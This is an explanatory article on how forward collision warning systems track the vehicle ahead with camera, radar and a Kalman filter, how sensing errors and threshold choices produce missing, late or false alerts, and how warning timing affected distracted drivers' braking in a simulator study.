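# How wrong collision warnings affect distracted drivers' braking

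## How a collision warning reaches the driver

Forward collision warning (FCW) is a car safety system that alerts the driver when a crash with the vehicle ahead is near, but leaves the braking to the driver. It is mainly meant to prevent rear-end crashes. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, reported that these make up about 28% of all collisions. They cited a 1993 analysis in which driver inattention contributed to more than 60% of rear-end crashes and poor visibility to 2%.

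Distraction is a form of inattention in which something other than driving, such as a text message, takes the driver's eyes or mind off the road. The share of crashes that involve distraction is hard to know. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US auto insurers, reported in August 2026 that police usually fail to note drivers' phone use in crash reports.

Suppose a driver looks down at a phone while the car closes on a slower one ahead at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Sensors register the slower car, and tracking software calculates how far away it is and how fast the gap is shrinking. If those two numbers meet the conditions of an alert rule, the system issues a warning. The driver then has to look up, grasp the situation, decide to brake and press the pedal. This sequence, from sensor reading to braking, is the alert chain. Each step uses only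 the output of the step before it, so the driver can't tell from the warning alone whether the sensors were right.

Mihalascu's *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* notes that timing and thresholds vary with each manufacturer's calibration. The steps are easiest to follow in a design that anyone can inspect, such as *Forward Collision Warning Using Sensor Fusion*, a worked example with code from MathWorks, the company that makes the engineering software MATLAB. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attack on the same design.

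### From camera and radar to the lead vehicle

The MathWorks test car has a forward-facing camera system, a radar and a motion sensor. The camera system outputs a list of objects, classified by type, ten times a second, and the positions of the lane boundaries twenty times a second. The radar outputs its own list of objects, without types, twenty times a second. The motion sensor measures the car's speed and rate of turn. If the distracted driver is closing on an object ahead at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by half a metre between radar lists and by one metre between camera lists.

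The usual reason for combining cameras and radar is that cameras are good at identifying objects, and radar is good at measuring their distance and closing speed. A second reason is that the sensors make different errors, so one can check the other. *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson, 2002) describes an early braking system in a Volvo V70 that combined a millimetre-wave radar with a laser sensor. The laser sensor was added as a check because the radar can receive a strong echo from a tin can. The car braked only if both sensors detected the obstacle, and the laser sensor sometimes failed to register the inflatable car used as a target, so the system missed some crashes it should have softened.

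For safety purposes, a sensor is independent of a failed or attacked component if its readings do not pass through that component. The radar therefore offers protection against a fault in the camera. It does not protect against a fault in the tracking software, because both sensors' readings pass through the same tracker in the MathWorks design.

Before tracking begins, the software discards most radar detections. Guard rails, traffic signs and the road median all return echoes that would otherwise appear as false objects along the edges of the road. The software keeps objects that are moving near the car or standing still directly in front of it.

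The software matches each remaining detection to an object it is already following, called a track, or starts a new track if the detection lies too far from all existing ones. New tracks are tentative because some detections are spurious. A track is confirmed once detections have supported it in two out of three updates, which takes about a tenth of a second at twenty updates a second. If the sensors lose a car whose track is confirmed, the software continues the track by prediction alone and deletes it only after five misses in a row, or a quarter of a second.

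The software then chooses the lead vehicle, which is the vehicle directly ahead that the system tracks. It discards every track outside the lane boundaries, including a car in the next lane, however close, and picks the nearest confirmed track that is left. If the current lane report is unusable, it uses the last valid boundaries. The alert depends on this choice because the rule applied later uses only the lead vehicle's distance and speed.

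### Tracking with a Kalman filter

The sensors' readings are noisy, so two successive measurements of the gap may differ by more than the gap has changed. A warning that followed every jump would flicker on and off. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates distance and speed by combining its prediction with each new measurement. Ma and colleagues' version tracks the lead vehicle's distance, speed and acceleration, both along the road and across it. It takes in eight measurements at every step, four from the camera and four from the radar.

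The filter alternates between two steps.

1. Predict. Starting from the latest estimate, the filter works out by simple physics where the lead vehicle should be one time step later.
2. Correct. The filter compares the new measurement with the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement.

For a single quantity such as the gap, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

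where K is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the last estimate of the gap was 40.0 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s. One step of 0.05 s later the prediction is 39.5 m. The radar, however, reads 40.5 m, a difference of 1 m. With a weight of 0.2 the filter adds a fifth of that difference, and the new estimate is 39.7 m.

The weight K depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement. If P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error, then K = P/(P + R). In the example, P is 1 and R is 4, so K is 0.2. The more precise the sensor, the smaller R is and the more the measurement changes the estimate. The full filter uses matrices instead of single numbers, so a measurement of speed can also improve the estimate of distance.

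The filter starts each prediction from its previous estimate, so every estimate carries traces of earlier measurements. This smooths out noise, but it also lets an error persist after its cause has passed. Ma and colleagues note that the uncertainties in their filter do not depend on the measurements, so one could compute both them and the weights in advance. A sensor that starts giving wrong readings therefore keeps the weight it had when it was working. The main protection in the MathWorks design comes earlier, where the system does not assign a detection to a track that is too far from it. This protects much better against large errors than against small ones, which can still be enough to change the alert.

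### The alert rule

The tracker gives the alert rule the gap to the lead vehicle and the closing speed, v. The MathWorks design assigns every situation one of three colours.

- Green: there is no vehicle ahead in the lane, or the lead vehicle is not getting closer.
- Red: the lead vehicle is getting closer, and the gap is at or below a safe distance of 1.2v + v²/(0.8g), where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s².
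- Yellow: the lead vehicle is getting closer, but the gap is still above that distance.

MathWorks attributes the formula to the automatic braking test protocol of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars' safety. The first term, 1.2v, is the distance by which the gap shrinks in 1.2 seconds at a constant closing speed v. The code labels the 1.2 seconds as the driver's delay before starting to brake. The second term is the stopping-distance formula, v²/(2a), with a braking rate a of 0.4g, which makes the denominator 0.8g. The warning therefore turns red at the last moment at which a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react, and then brakes steadily at 0.4g, would just avoid hitting the car ahead.

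When the driver with the phone is closing at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1.2 × 10 = 12 m while the driver reacts and by another 100/(0.8 × 9.8) ≈ 12.8 m while the car brakes. The light therefore turns red when the gap is 24.8 m.

The time to collision is the gap to the lead vehicle divided by the closing speed. At 24.8 m and 10 m/s, it is about 2.5 seconds. Some systems set their limit as a time to collision. MathWorks describes FCW in general as warning the driver when either the distance or the time to collision crosses a safe limit. The two kinds of limit behave differently as speed rises because the braking term in the distance formula grows with the square of the closing speed, so the warning has to come at a longer time to collision as well as a greater distance.

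| Closing speed | Reaction (1.2 s) | Braking (0.4g) | Red at or below | Time to collision at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 6.0 m | 3.2 m | 9.2 m | 1.8 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12.0 m | 12.8 m | 24.8 m | 2.5 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 24.0 m | 51.0 m | 75.0 m | 3.8 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 36.0 m | 114.8 m | 150.8 m | 5.0 s |

The bottom row requires a long sensor range. The simulated radar that Ma and colleagues used reaches 85 m. With that range, the rule could not give its full notice to a driver closing at much more than 21 m/s on an obstacle such as a stationary motorway queue.

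The rule is based on braking at 0.4g, or about 3.9 m/s², but the Volvo that Jansson and colleagues tested could brake at 5 to 7 m/s². At 7 m/s², a driver closing at 10 m/s needs only 7.1 m to match the speed of the car ahead. If the red warning light comes on at 24.8 m, that driver can take almost 1.8 seconds to react and still avoid a collision. The rule therefore leaves some margin for a driver who reacts slowly but brakes hard. It leaves none for braking by the car ahead, because the formula treats that car's speed as constant. The tracker estimates the car's acceleration, but the rule does not use the estimate.

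The warning algorithm that Lee and colleagues tested in a driving simulator includes the deceleration of both vehicles and allows 1.5 seconds for the driver's reaction. Designers assume different values for this reaction time, which is the delay between a warning or hazard and the driver's first response. In the US government's test of automatic braking, the person or machine playing the driver presses the brake pedal 1.0 second after the warning, give or take a tenth. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, assuming a reaction time of 1.0, 1.2 or 1.5 seconds makes the reaction part of the distance 10, 12 or 15 m. Experiments are needed to find out how long distracted drivers actually take to react.

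### From the warning to the brake

The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines the warning as a sound together with a visual signal, designed to make the driver act at once to avoid a crash ahead. The sound must pulse 6 to 12 times a second, at 15 to 30 decibels above the noise in the cabin, and the car must turn down the music while it sounds. The visual signal is a steady red crash symbol close to the driver's forward line of sight. That position suits a driver who is looking at or near the road, but one looking at a phone in their lap probably has to rely mostly on the sound. The standard has no equivalent of the yellow stage.

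Carmakers can add to this. In one production vehicle, the driver gets a sound, a visual warning and possibly a short jerk of the brakes, according to the manual from Mopar, the parts and service brand of the carmaker Stellantis. If the driver still does nothing, the car applies limited braking itself.

That last step is where FCW ends and automatic emergency braking (AEB) begins, which applies the brakes itself when it calculates that a crash is imminent. The two started as separate products and now nearly always come together. The law that Congress passed in 2021 treats them as a pair, with the car alerting the driver to an imminent collision and braking if the driver fails to, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

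Designers have to choose when AEB intervenes. Jansson and colleagues named two aims that no system can fully meet together, avoiding all collisions and never intervening wrongly, and they gave priority to the second. Their Volvo braked only when the driver could no longer avoid the collision by braking or steering. By then it was too late to prevent most crashes, and the system could only make them less severe. In tests against a stationary target at 30 to 70 km/h, it reduced the car's speed by 10 to 17 km/h. The current US standard is much stricter. In its tests with a stopped lead vehicle, the car must avoid contact at up to 80 km/h without any help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. A system that meets this standard must brake sooner, on less certain evidence, which increases the risk of phantom braking, or automatic braking with no real obstacle.

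Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In ordinary traffic, adaptive cruise control does the braking to hold a set gap to the lead vehicle. The driver has to brake whenever the system does not. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a presentation for IIHS, notes that the system typically does not stop for traffic lights, may react too slowly when another car cuts in, and may have trouble sensing certain types of vehicle. For driver assistance in general, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) finds that the human keeps much the same responsibilities as in a car without it. In the US standard's tests with a lead vehicle, the car need not give a collision warning while adaptive cruise control is engaged, so a driver using partial automation may feel the brakes before hearing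 anything.

| System | Who brakes |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | The driver, after an alert |
| Automatic emergency braking | The car, if it judges a crash imminent |
| Partial automation | The car in routine traffic; the driver whenever the car does not |

### Wrong alerts, reliance and compliance

A warning can go wrong in four ways. The examples below all use the driver who closes at 10 m/s and should see the red warning at 24.8 m.

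| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing alert | No warning although the danger meets the system's criterion | The gap falls below 24.8 m and keeps falling, and the car stays silent. |
| Late alert | A warning that comes after the moment the design intended | The sound starts at 15 m, and a reaction of 1.2 seconds leaves 3 m for braking. |
| False alert | A warning with no danger and no cause the driver can see | The sound starts on an empty, straight road. |
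| Unnecessary alert | A warning with a visible cause that the driver does not judge dangerous | The car ahead slows to turn off, and the driver can see that it will be gone in time. |

The distinction between false and unnecessary alerts depends on the driver's judgement. When the car ahead is about to turn off, the alert rule treats it like any other lead vehicle getting closer, so red may be the correct output. The driver knows that the car is about to turn off, but the rule does not account for this.

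How a wrong alert affects braking depends on how the driver uses the system. False alerts do harm through compliance, which means acting on a warning when it sounds, as when a driver hears the alarm, looks up and brakes. Missing alerts do harm through reliance, which means treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the road ahead is safe, as when a driver reads to the end of a long message because the car has made no noise. A driver may do one without the other. Someone who has heard many pointless alarms may ignore the next one and still take silence as reassurance.

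Lee and colleagues sorted drivers in a simulator by how they responded to collision warnings and found that some did not comply. They considered distrust as one explanation and expected that, if it was correct, nuisance alarms in real cars would increase the number of drivers who do not comply.

Ma and colleagues use a much simpler model of the driver. Their simulated driver starts braking once the light has been red for one reaction time, and releases the brake once it has been yellow or green for just as long. The driver complies with every red light, relies completely on every yellow or green one, and never looks at the road. This is too extreme to describe people in general, but it is fairly close to how someone absorbed in a phone for two or three seconds behaves.

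### How many cars have these systems

Almost every new car in the United States now has both FCW and AEB. MITRE's *Market Penetration Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), from a data-sharing partnership of government and carmakers, reports that the share of vehicles with FCW rose from 12.8% in model year 2015 to 94% in model year 2023, counting vehicles built by the end of July 2023. The figures are based on about 98 million vehicles sold in the country.

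The best evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from a voluntary pledge by twenty carmakers to put AEB on at least 95% of their new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans with a weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) confirmed on December 2, 2026 that all twenty had done so. The pledge also covers warnings, since each manufacturer must attest that its alert timing meets some of the regulator's requirements. A week earlier, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, agency head Jonathan Morrison called AEB "standard on almost all light-duty vehicles today".

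The same announcement proposed to delay the binding standard for the major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, because model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary government tests. Results were somewhat better in IIHS's own tougher test, which includes runs at 50, 60 and 70 km/h against a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer. IIHS rated more than 70% of the 85 model year 2025 vehicles it evaluated acceptable or good, and more than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far. Roughly a quarter of the tested models were still rated below acceptable, and presumably nearly all of those were sold with the feature as standard equipment.

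Older cars will keep the share of vehicles on the road with these systems much lower for years. The average passenger vehicle in the United States is 12.8 years old. The National Safety Council, a US safety charity, cites an insurance industry estimate that 59% of registered vehicles will have some form of front crash prevention by 2029, and 55% will have AEB. Drivers who have the systems mostly leave them on. Moore reports that researchers who checked cars at dealerships in 2024 found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them on average, the same as in 2018.

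## How a sensing error becomes a wrong warning

A warning can be wrong even when no part of the system is broken. The camera may miss a motorcycle for half a second, or the software may track the car in the next lane. Every later step then works as designed but uses incorrect data. The table lists common errors and the wrong alerts they tend to produce.

| Fault | What happens | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
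| Missed detection | The sensors do not register the vehicle ahead | Missing alert, or a late one if they register it again in time |
| Misplaced detection | An object beside the road appears to be in the car's path | Unnecessary alert |
| Radar reflection | An echo from a roadside object becomes a track | False alert |
| Wrong lead vehicle | The software follows a different car from the one directly ahead | Missing or unnecessary alert |
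| Tracker lag | The estimate trails behind a sudden change | Late alert |
| Badly set threshold | The rule reacts too readily or too reluctantly | Unnecessary alert, or a warning too late to help |

### Missed and misplaced detections

Trackers can bridge short gaps in detection, as the MathWorks design does. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine misses in a row. In its example of a stopped car ahead, five further misses lead to a crash.

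A longer gap in detection can cause a further delay after the vehicle reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated an automated car on a highway that lost track of the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. With a collision warning, the driver's reaction time would add to such a delay.

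Production cars miss some kinds of vehicle more often than others. In IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*, test cars warned in about 9 out of 10 trials with a standard passenger car target, below 8 out of 10 with school buses, fire trucks and large trailers, and about 7 out of 10 with motorcycles. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, from February 2025, found that some cars still barely slowed or gave no timely warning, and that motorcycles remained a particular problem. But even poorly rated cars gave timely alerts in most trials with a passenger car or semitrailer.

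Bad visibility can hide an ordinary car too. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system that relies only on cameras. In Tesla's records, investigators found more crashes in conditions like those of the crashes that prompted the inquiry. In each, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. It also failed to detect that its view was impaired, or alerted the driver too late. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026. The findings don't include a failure rate, and gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

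Sensors can also miss a vehicle at very short range. The radar and laser sensor in the Volvo prototype that Jansson and colleagues tested had a field of view of only about 8 degrees, and both lost the target when it was closer than 10 metres. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports simulator tests of OpenPilot, driver assistance software that owners can add to more than 300 car models. The software often failed to detect the vehicle in front at close range.

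A detection in the wrong place has the opposite effect. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a simulated braking system that draws a rectangle around each vehicle in the camera image. When a parked car is at an angle to the camera, the bottom corners of the rectangle extend beyond the wheels, so a car at the kerb appears to stand in the road. The first version of the system called for braking at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also called for braking in 29 of 46 runs without a collision, mainly because of parked cars. If such a system only gave warnings, a warning about a parked car would be an unnecessary alert to a driver who connected it with the car, and a false alert to one who did not.

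### False echoes and the wrong lead vehicle

An echo from a roadside object causes a false alert if the software tracks it as an object in the car's lane. Jansson and colleagues drove their prototype through city and highway traffic with its braking disabled to see when it would have braked wrongly. The errors occurred mainly at low speed with many objects close in front, and all of them seemed to come from bad measurements, false targets or tracks that had started badly. The team found no clear case in which the system misjudged an object it had already tracked for several readings, which supports confirming a track before acting on it.

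The cause is harder to establish in cars on the road. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers 475 reports of Honda Insights and Passports braking suddenly with no apparent obstruction. Three reports allege a crash. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system, while many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem. Recordings do not always reveal the cause. A reviewer may approve of braking for a "ghost object" because the scene looks dangerous for some other reason (Betschinske and Peters, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, 2025).

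Cars without radar can also brake when nothing is in the way. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) examined complaints that Teslas on cruise control suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph with no vehicle ahead in their lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the complaint data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, without ruling out a defect.

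Software that suppresses echoes from roadside objects such as signs can also discard the echo from a stopped car, because both are stationary. The driver then gets no warning.

Errors in the lane boundaries can make the software choose the wrong lead vehicle. Suppose the road bends to the left just as the camera loses the lane markings. The MathWorks design keeps using the last valid boundaries, which may still point straight ahead and so include a car in the right-hand lane. If that car is nearer than the true lead vehicle, the software selects it. The driver then gets an unnecessary alert if the selected car slows down. If the selected car keeps pace with the driver's car, the light stays green even if the gap to the true lead vehicle is shrinking.

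*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined how well lane keeping systems report trouble detecting lane markings, using about 11 hours of ordinary driving in 13 production vehicle models. It estimated that the dashboard showed lanes as undetected in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. The estimate comes from a statistical model because there is no record of when the markings were truly perceivable. Although the study covered lane keeping rather than collision warnings, a warning system that uses lanes to identify the lead vehicle needs the same information.

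Curves can also take the lead vehicle out of the radar's view. In *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025), the radar on a driverless racing car lost track of the car ahead when either car entered or left a sharp curve.

Rivian recalled 24,214 vehicles in September 2025 because their hands-free driving software could fail to identify the lead vehicle correctly (NHTSA, *Hands-Free Highway Assist Software May Incorrectly Identify Other Vehicles*, 2025). According to Claims Journal (2025), Rivian identified the defect after the system misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver failed to maintain control.

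### What a filter does with an error

The following calculation uses a hypothetical car to show how a tracker passes on an error. The car's filter tracks only the closing speed, treats it as constant, and corrects its estimate 20 times a second, giving each new measurement a weight of 0.2. The true closing speed is 10 m/s, and the system measures the gap correctly.

In one frame the sensor is wrong by 15 m/s. It gives a closing speed of −5 m/s, as if the lead vehicle were pulling away. The new estimate is

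10 + 0.2 × (−5 − 10) = 7 m/s

At 7 m/s, the alert turns red when the gap falls below 14.7 m instead of 24.8 m. If the next frames are correct, the error shrinks by a fifth with each one, from 3 m/s to 2.4, 1.9 and so on. If the sensor stays wrong, the error grows.

| Wrong frames in a row | Estimated closing speed | Red at or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 m/s | 24.8 m |
| 1 | 7.0 m/s | 14.7 m |
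| 2 | 4.6 m/s | 8.2 m |
| 3 | 2.7 m/s | 4.1 m |
| 4 | 1.1 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 5 | −0.1 m/s | Never: the light is green |

After five wrong frames, or a quarter of a second, the lead vehicle seems to be moving away and the alert turns green, although the driver is still closing on it at 10 m/s.

A sensing fault can still delay the warning after the fault itself has ended. If the fault begins in the frame in which the light should turn red, one wrong frame delays the red light by 0.3 seconds. Five wrong frames delay it by about 0.6 seconds, and by then the gap is less than 19 m. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react would have less than 7 m left and would have to brake at about 7.4 m/s², nearly twice the rate that the rule assumes.

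The filter reduces random noise much more than it reduces a sustained, one-sided error. Errors that are independent from one frame to the next partly cancel out. For a weight K, the filter multiplies their typical size by √(K/(2 − K)), which is one third when K is 0.2. With the same K, an error that always points the same way builds up in the estimate, which includes 1 − 0.8ⁿ of it after n frames. That is 67% after five frames and 99% after about a second, so the error carries through to the warning.

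Duration matters for phantom objects too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores false detections by how much they would disrupt the car's speed. A false detection that required mild braking of 1.46 m/s² over 24 frames scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² over three frames scored 9.5 m/s.

A lower weight would suppress more noise but make the tracker slower to respond to real changes. With a weight of 0.2, the estimate in this example trails a steadily changing speed by 0.2 seconds. If the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the estimated closing speed soon lags by 1 m/s. When the true closing speed reaches 10 m/s, the estimate is 9 m/s, so the red alert distance is 21.1 m instead of 24.8 m. With a weight of 0.1, the lag would be 0.45 seconds. A filter that also tracks acceleration, like the one Ma and colleagues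 used, can reduce this lag.

Waiting for confirmation adds another delay. The simplified braking system that Betschinske and Peters built assesses a predicted collision only after the prediction has lasted more than 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3 m in that time.

### What the threshold adds

The tracker's estimate changes gradually, but the warning switches abruptly between yellow and red. When the true closing speed is 10 m/s, an error of 1 m/s changes the distance at which the red alert starts by almost 4 m. This usually doesn't affect the warning, because the gap is much larger or smaller than that distance. When the gap is close to it, even a small error can determine whether the light is red or yellow, and therefore whether a distracted driver who waits for red brakes or keeps reading.

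The limit at which the system acts can itself be set wrong. Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 because their collision avoidance system could brake earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) traces the problem to the tuning of the camera software, and the remedy was to retune it. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a car following closely behind hit the braking vehicle. If the system was reacting too soon to a real vehicle ahead, this was not phantom braking.

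A threshold can also be too high for an unusual case. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a braking rule in simulated encounters with a braking lead vehicle. The rule missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. In those 75, the car approached a stopped vehicle so slowly that both measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact. A warning system with this flaw would give no warning, but this would not be a missing alert in the strict sense because the situation never met the system's criterion for warning.

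Outside testers often can't tell whether the sensors or the decision rule failed. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, drove two production cars at a stationary dummy vehicle. In 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, automatic emergency braking stopped the car 16 times, and the test driver had to intervene in the other four. Some of the failures occurred under conditions covered by the UN braking regulation. But adaptive cruise control stopped the cars in almost every run, which suggests that their sensors could detect the target.

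The car's speed had varied about six times as much before the failures as before the successes. The system may have treated the driver's use of the pedals as a sign of attention and held back. Cellina and colleagues had told their drivers to steer as little as possible because steering can have this effect. However, they compared only five unsuccessful runs with seven successful ones and did not establish a cause.

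Good results in a standard test may not carry over to a slightly different situation. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four 2026 models tested by AAA, the US motoring organisation, avoided a crash in standardised left-turn tests, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path.

### Why a second sensor is not enough

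A correct radar reading does not cancel out a camera error if the software averages the two readings. Suppose the filter in the example gives both sensors equal weight. The camera is wrong by 15 m/s and the radar is right, so the combined reading is wrong by 7.5 m/s. After five frames, the estimated closing speed is about 5 m/s, and the red alert distance has fallen from 24.8 m to 9.1 m.

At least one of the two readings must be wrong, since the lead vehicle cannot be approaching at 10 m/s and moving away at 5 m/s at the same time. Averaging them hides this conflict. The second sensor helps only if the system compares the readings before combining them and changes its behaviour when they disagree, as consistency checks are meant to ensure.

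The designer has to decide what the system should do when its two sensors disagree. If it acts only when both detect an obstacle, as the Volvo prototype did, it will react to fewer false obstacles but will fail to act if either sensor misses a real one. If it acts when either sensor detects an obstacle, it will miss fewer real obstacles but react to more false ones. Suppose each sensor independently misses 5% of real obstacles and wrongly detects one in 1% of harmless scenes. A system that requires both detections would miss about 10% of real obstacles and react to 0.01% of harmless scenes. A system that requires only one would miss 0.25% of real obstacles and react to about 2% of harmless scenes.

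| Rule | Real obstacles missed | False detections in harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% |
| Both must detect it | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Either may detect it | 0.25% | 1.99% |

These figures are too favourable if the same fog or glare affects both sensors. A backup system can also have the same fault it is supposed to catch. Chen and colleagues note that AEB in some cars may use the same camera predictions as the rest of the driver assistance system, while in other cars it has separate sensors.

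### How a fault differs from an attack

An ordinary fault can occur at any point in a drive. In the filter example, a five-frame fault has almost no effect on the red light if it ends more than a second before the light should come on. It can do harm during a window of about 2.5 seconds, which includes the time the driver needs to react. If such a fault occurs at a random moment in an hour of driving with one dangerous approach, it has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of falling in that window.

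Real faults are less random. Glare can blind the camera and the driver at once, and a sharp bend can hide a queue of cars from both. Such conditions make a fault more likely when the driver most needs a warning. Even so, the faults are not designed to produce a particular outcome.

An attacker can choose when the error occurs and what form it takes. A sudden jump of 15 m/s is easy to recognise as implausible, but a series of smaller errors in the same direction can pass for normal readings and still add up in the filter. In the simulated attack by Ma and colleagues, the false camera readings had to stay physically plausible, and the attacker planned them in advance so that the warning light would change only at the chosen time.

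## Early, late and missing warnings: what happens to braking

The harm done by a wrong warning depends on how much a correct one would have helped. Lee and colleagues measured this with 120 distracted drivers in the Iowa Driving Simulator, a real car body on a moving platform in front of projected scenery.

### What a correct warning achieves

The drivers, aged 25 to 55, thought they were there to judge how realistic the simulator was. Occasionally a recorded voice asked them to press a button near the rear-view mirror. This started a display of single digits that changed four times a second, and the drivers had to count the fours. Twice, once at 56 km/h and once at 88 km/h, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake to a stop. Other traffic left little room to steer around it.

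A third of the drivers had no warning system, a third got an early warning, and a third got a late one. Both warnings were a tone with a small icon. They differed only in how hard the alert rule assumed the driver would brake, which was 0.40g for the early warning and 0.75g for the late one. On average, the early warning came 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, and the late one came 1.34 seconds after.

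The late warning came at the time its rule specified, so it was not strictly a late alert, but it still shows the effect of a 1.2-second delay.

| Average result | No warning | Late warning | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that ended in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| Impact speed, counting avoided collisions as zero | 4.7 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| From the lead vehicle's braking to release of the accelerator | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
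| From first touch of the brake to maximum braking | 1.42 s | 1.74 s | 1.91 s |

Compared with no warning, the early warning cut collisions by 80.7% and the late one by 50.0%. Assuming that severity is proportional to kinetic energy, Lee and colleagues also estimated that the warnings reduced severity by 96.5% and 87.5%, respectively. These severity figures only approximate the reduction in average energy, because they match the result of squaring the average impact speeds, whereas average energy depends on the average of the squared speeds.

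The situations were also much more severe than drivers normally face, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how the three conditions compare than of how many crashes a warning would prevent on the road.

### How the warning helps

To respond, a driver has to release the accelerator, move the foot to the brake and press it. The warning shortened only the first step. Drivers moved their foot to the brake no faster with a warning than without one, and they did not brake significantly harder. They pressed the pedal more gradually, presumably because they had started sooner and did not need a panic stop.

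Lee and colleagues conclude that the warning only brings the driver's attention back to the road, and that the driver then looks at the scene and decides how to brake. If the sound itself triggered the braking, a more urgent sound should make drivers brake faster or harder. The team tested this on 40 more drivers by making the tone 10 decibels quieter or louder and found no systematic effect.

That result does not show how loud a warning must be in a real car. The standard tone was only about 3 to 8 decibels above the simulated road and engine noise, whereas the current US standard requires 15 to 30 decibels above cabin noise. A driver playing music may not hear a quiet tone.

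Drivers' pedal use also suggests that they were responding to what they saw. Those who released the accelerator late made up for it by braking faster and harder. Most who responded early eased off the brake and pressed again, or paused partway, as the gap changed.

Early warnings also helped drivers who were not distracted. Another 20 people drove the less severe version of the situation without the counting task. They collided in 14.2% of events without a warning and 0.7% with an early one, compared with 37.9% and 2.1% for distracted drivers in the same situation. These figures must be estimates from a statistical model, since 0.7% of 20 events is less than one collision. But it is plausible that early warnings reduced collisions, because even a driver who is looking at the road can take a moment to notice that the car ahead is braking.

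The experiment's results can also be compared with the reaction time that designers assume. The first time the car ahead braked, drivers with a warning released the accelerator an average of 1.16 seconds after the warning. They took roughly another 0.4 seconds to move to the brake, so they began braking about 1.6 seconds after the warning, compared with the 1.2 seconds allowed in the MathWorks rule.

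A driver who is closing at 10 m/s and gets the red warning at 24.8 m has 8.8 m left after 1.6 seconds. To avoid a collision, the driver must then brake at 5.7 m/s², or 0.58g, instead of the 0.4g in the rule. Drivers in the simulator braked at an average of 0.60g at their first surprise. By this estimate, a correct warning leaves an average distracted driver almost no margin, and a driver who reacts more slowly than average would hit the car ahead.

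### Why a late warning still helps

The late warning halved the number of collisions, although drivers released the accelerator on average only 0.11 seconds sooner than with no warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warning probably helped the slowest drivers more than this average shows.

Lee and colleagues sorted 236 of the braking events into six groups by how the driver responded. In the worst group, drivers released the accelerator three seconds after the car ahead began to brake, and 85% of them crashed. Of the 34 events in this group, 24 had no warning, seven had a late one and three had an early one. So a late warning probably does little for a driver who was about to look up anyway, but it helps many who would otherwise have looked up far too late.

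Warnings don't prevent every collision. The two groups with the highest collision rates together contained 88 events, and the driver had received a warning in 46 of them.

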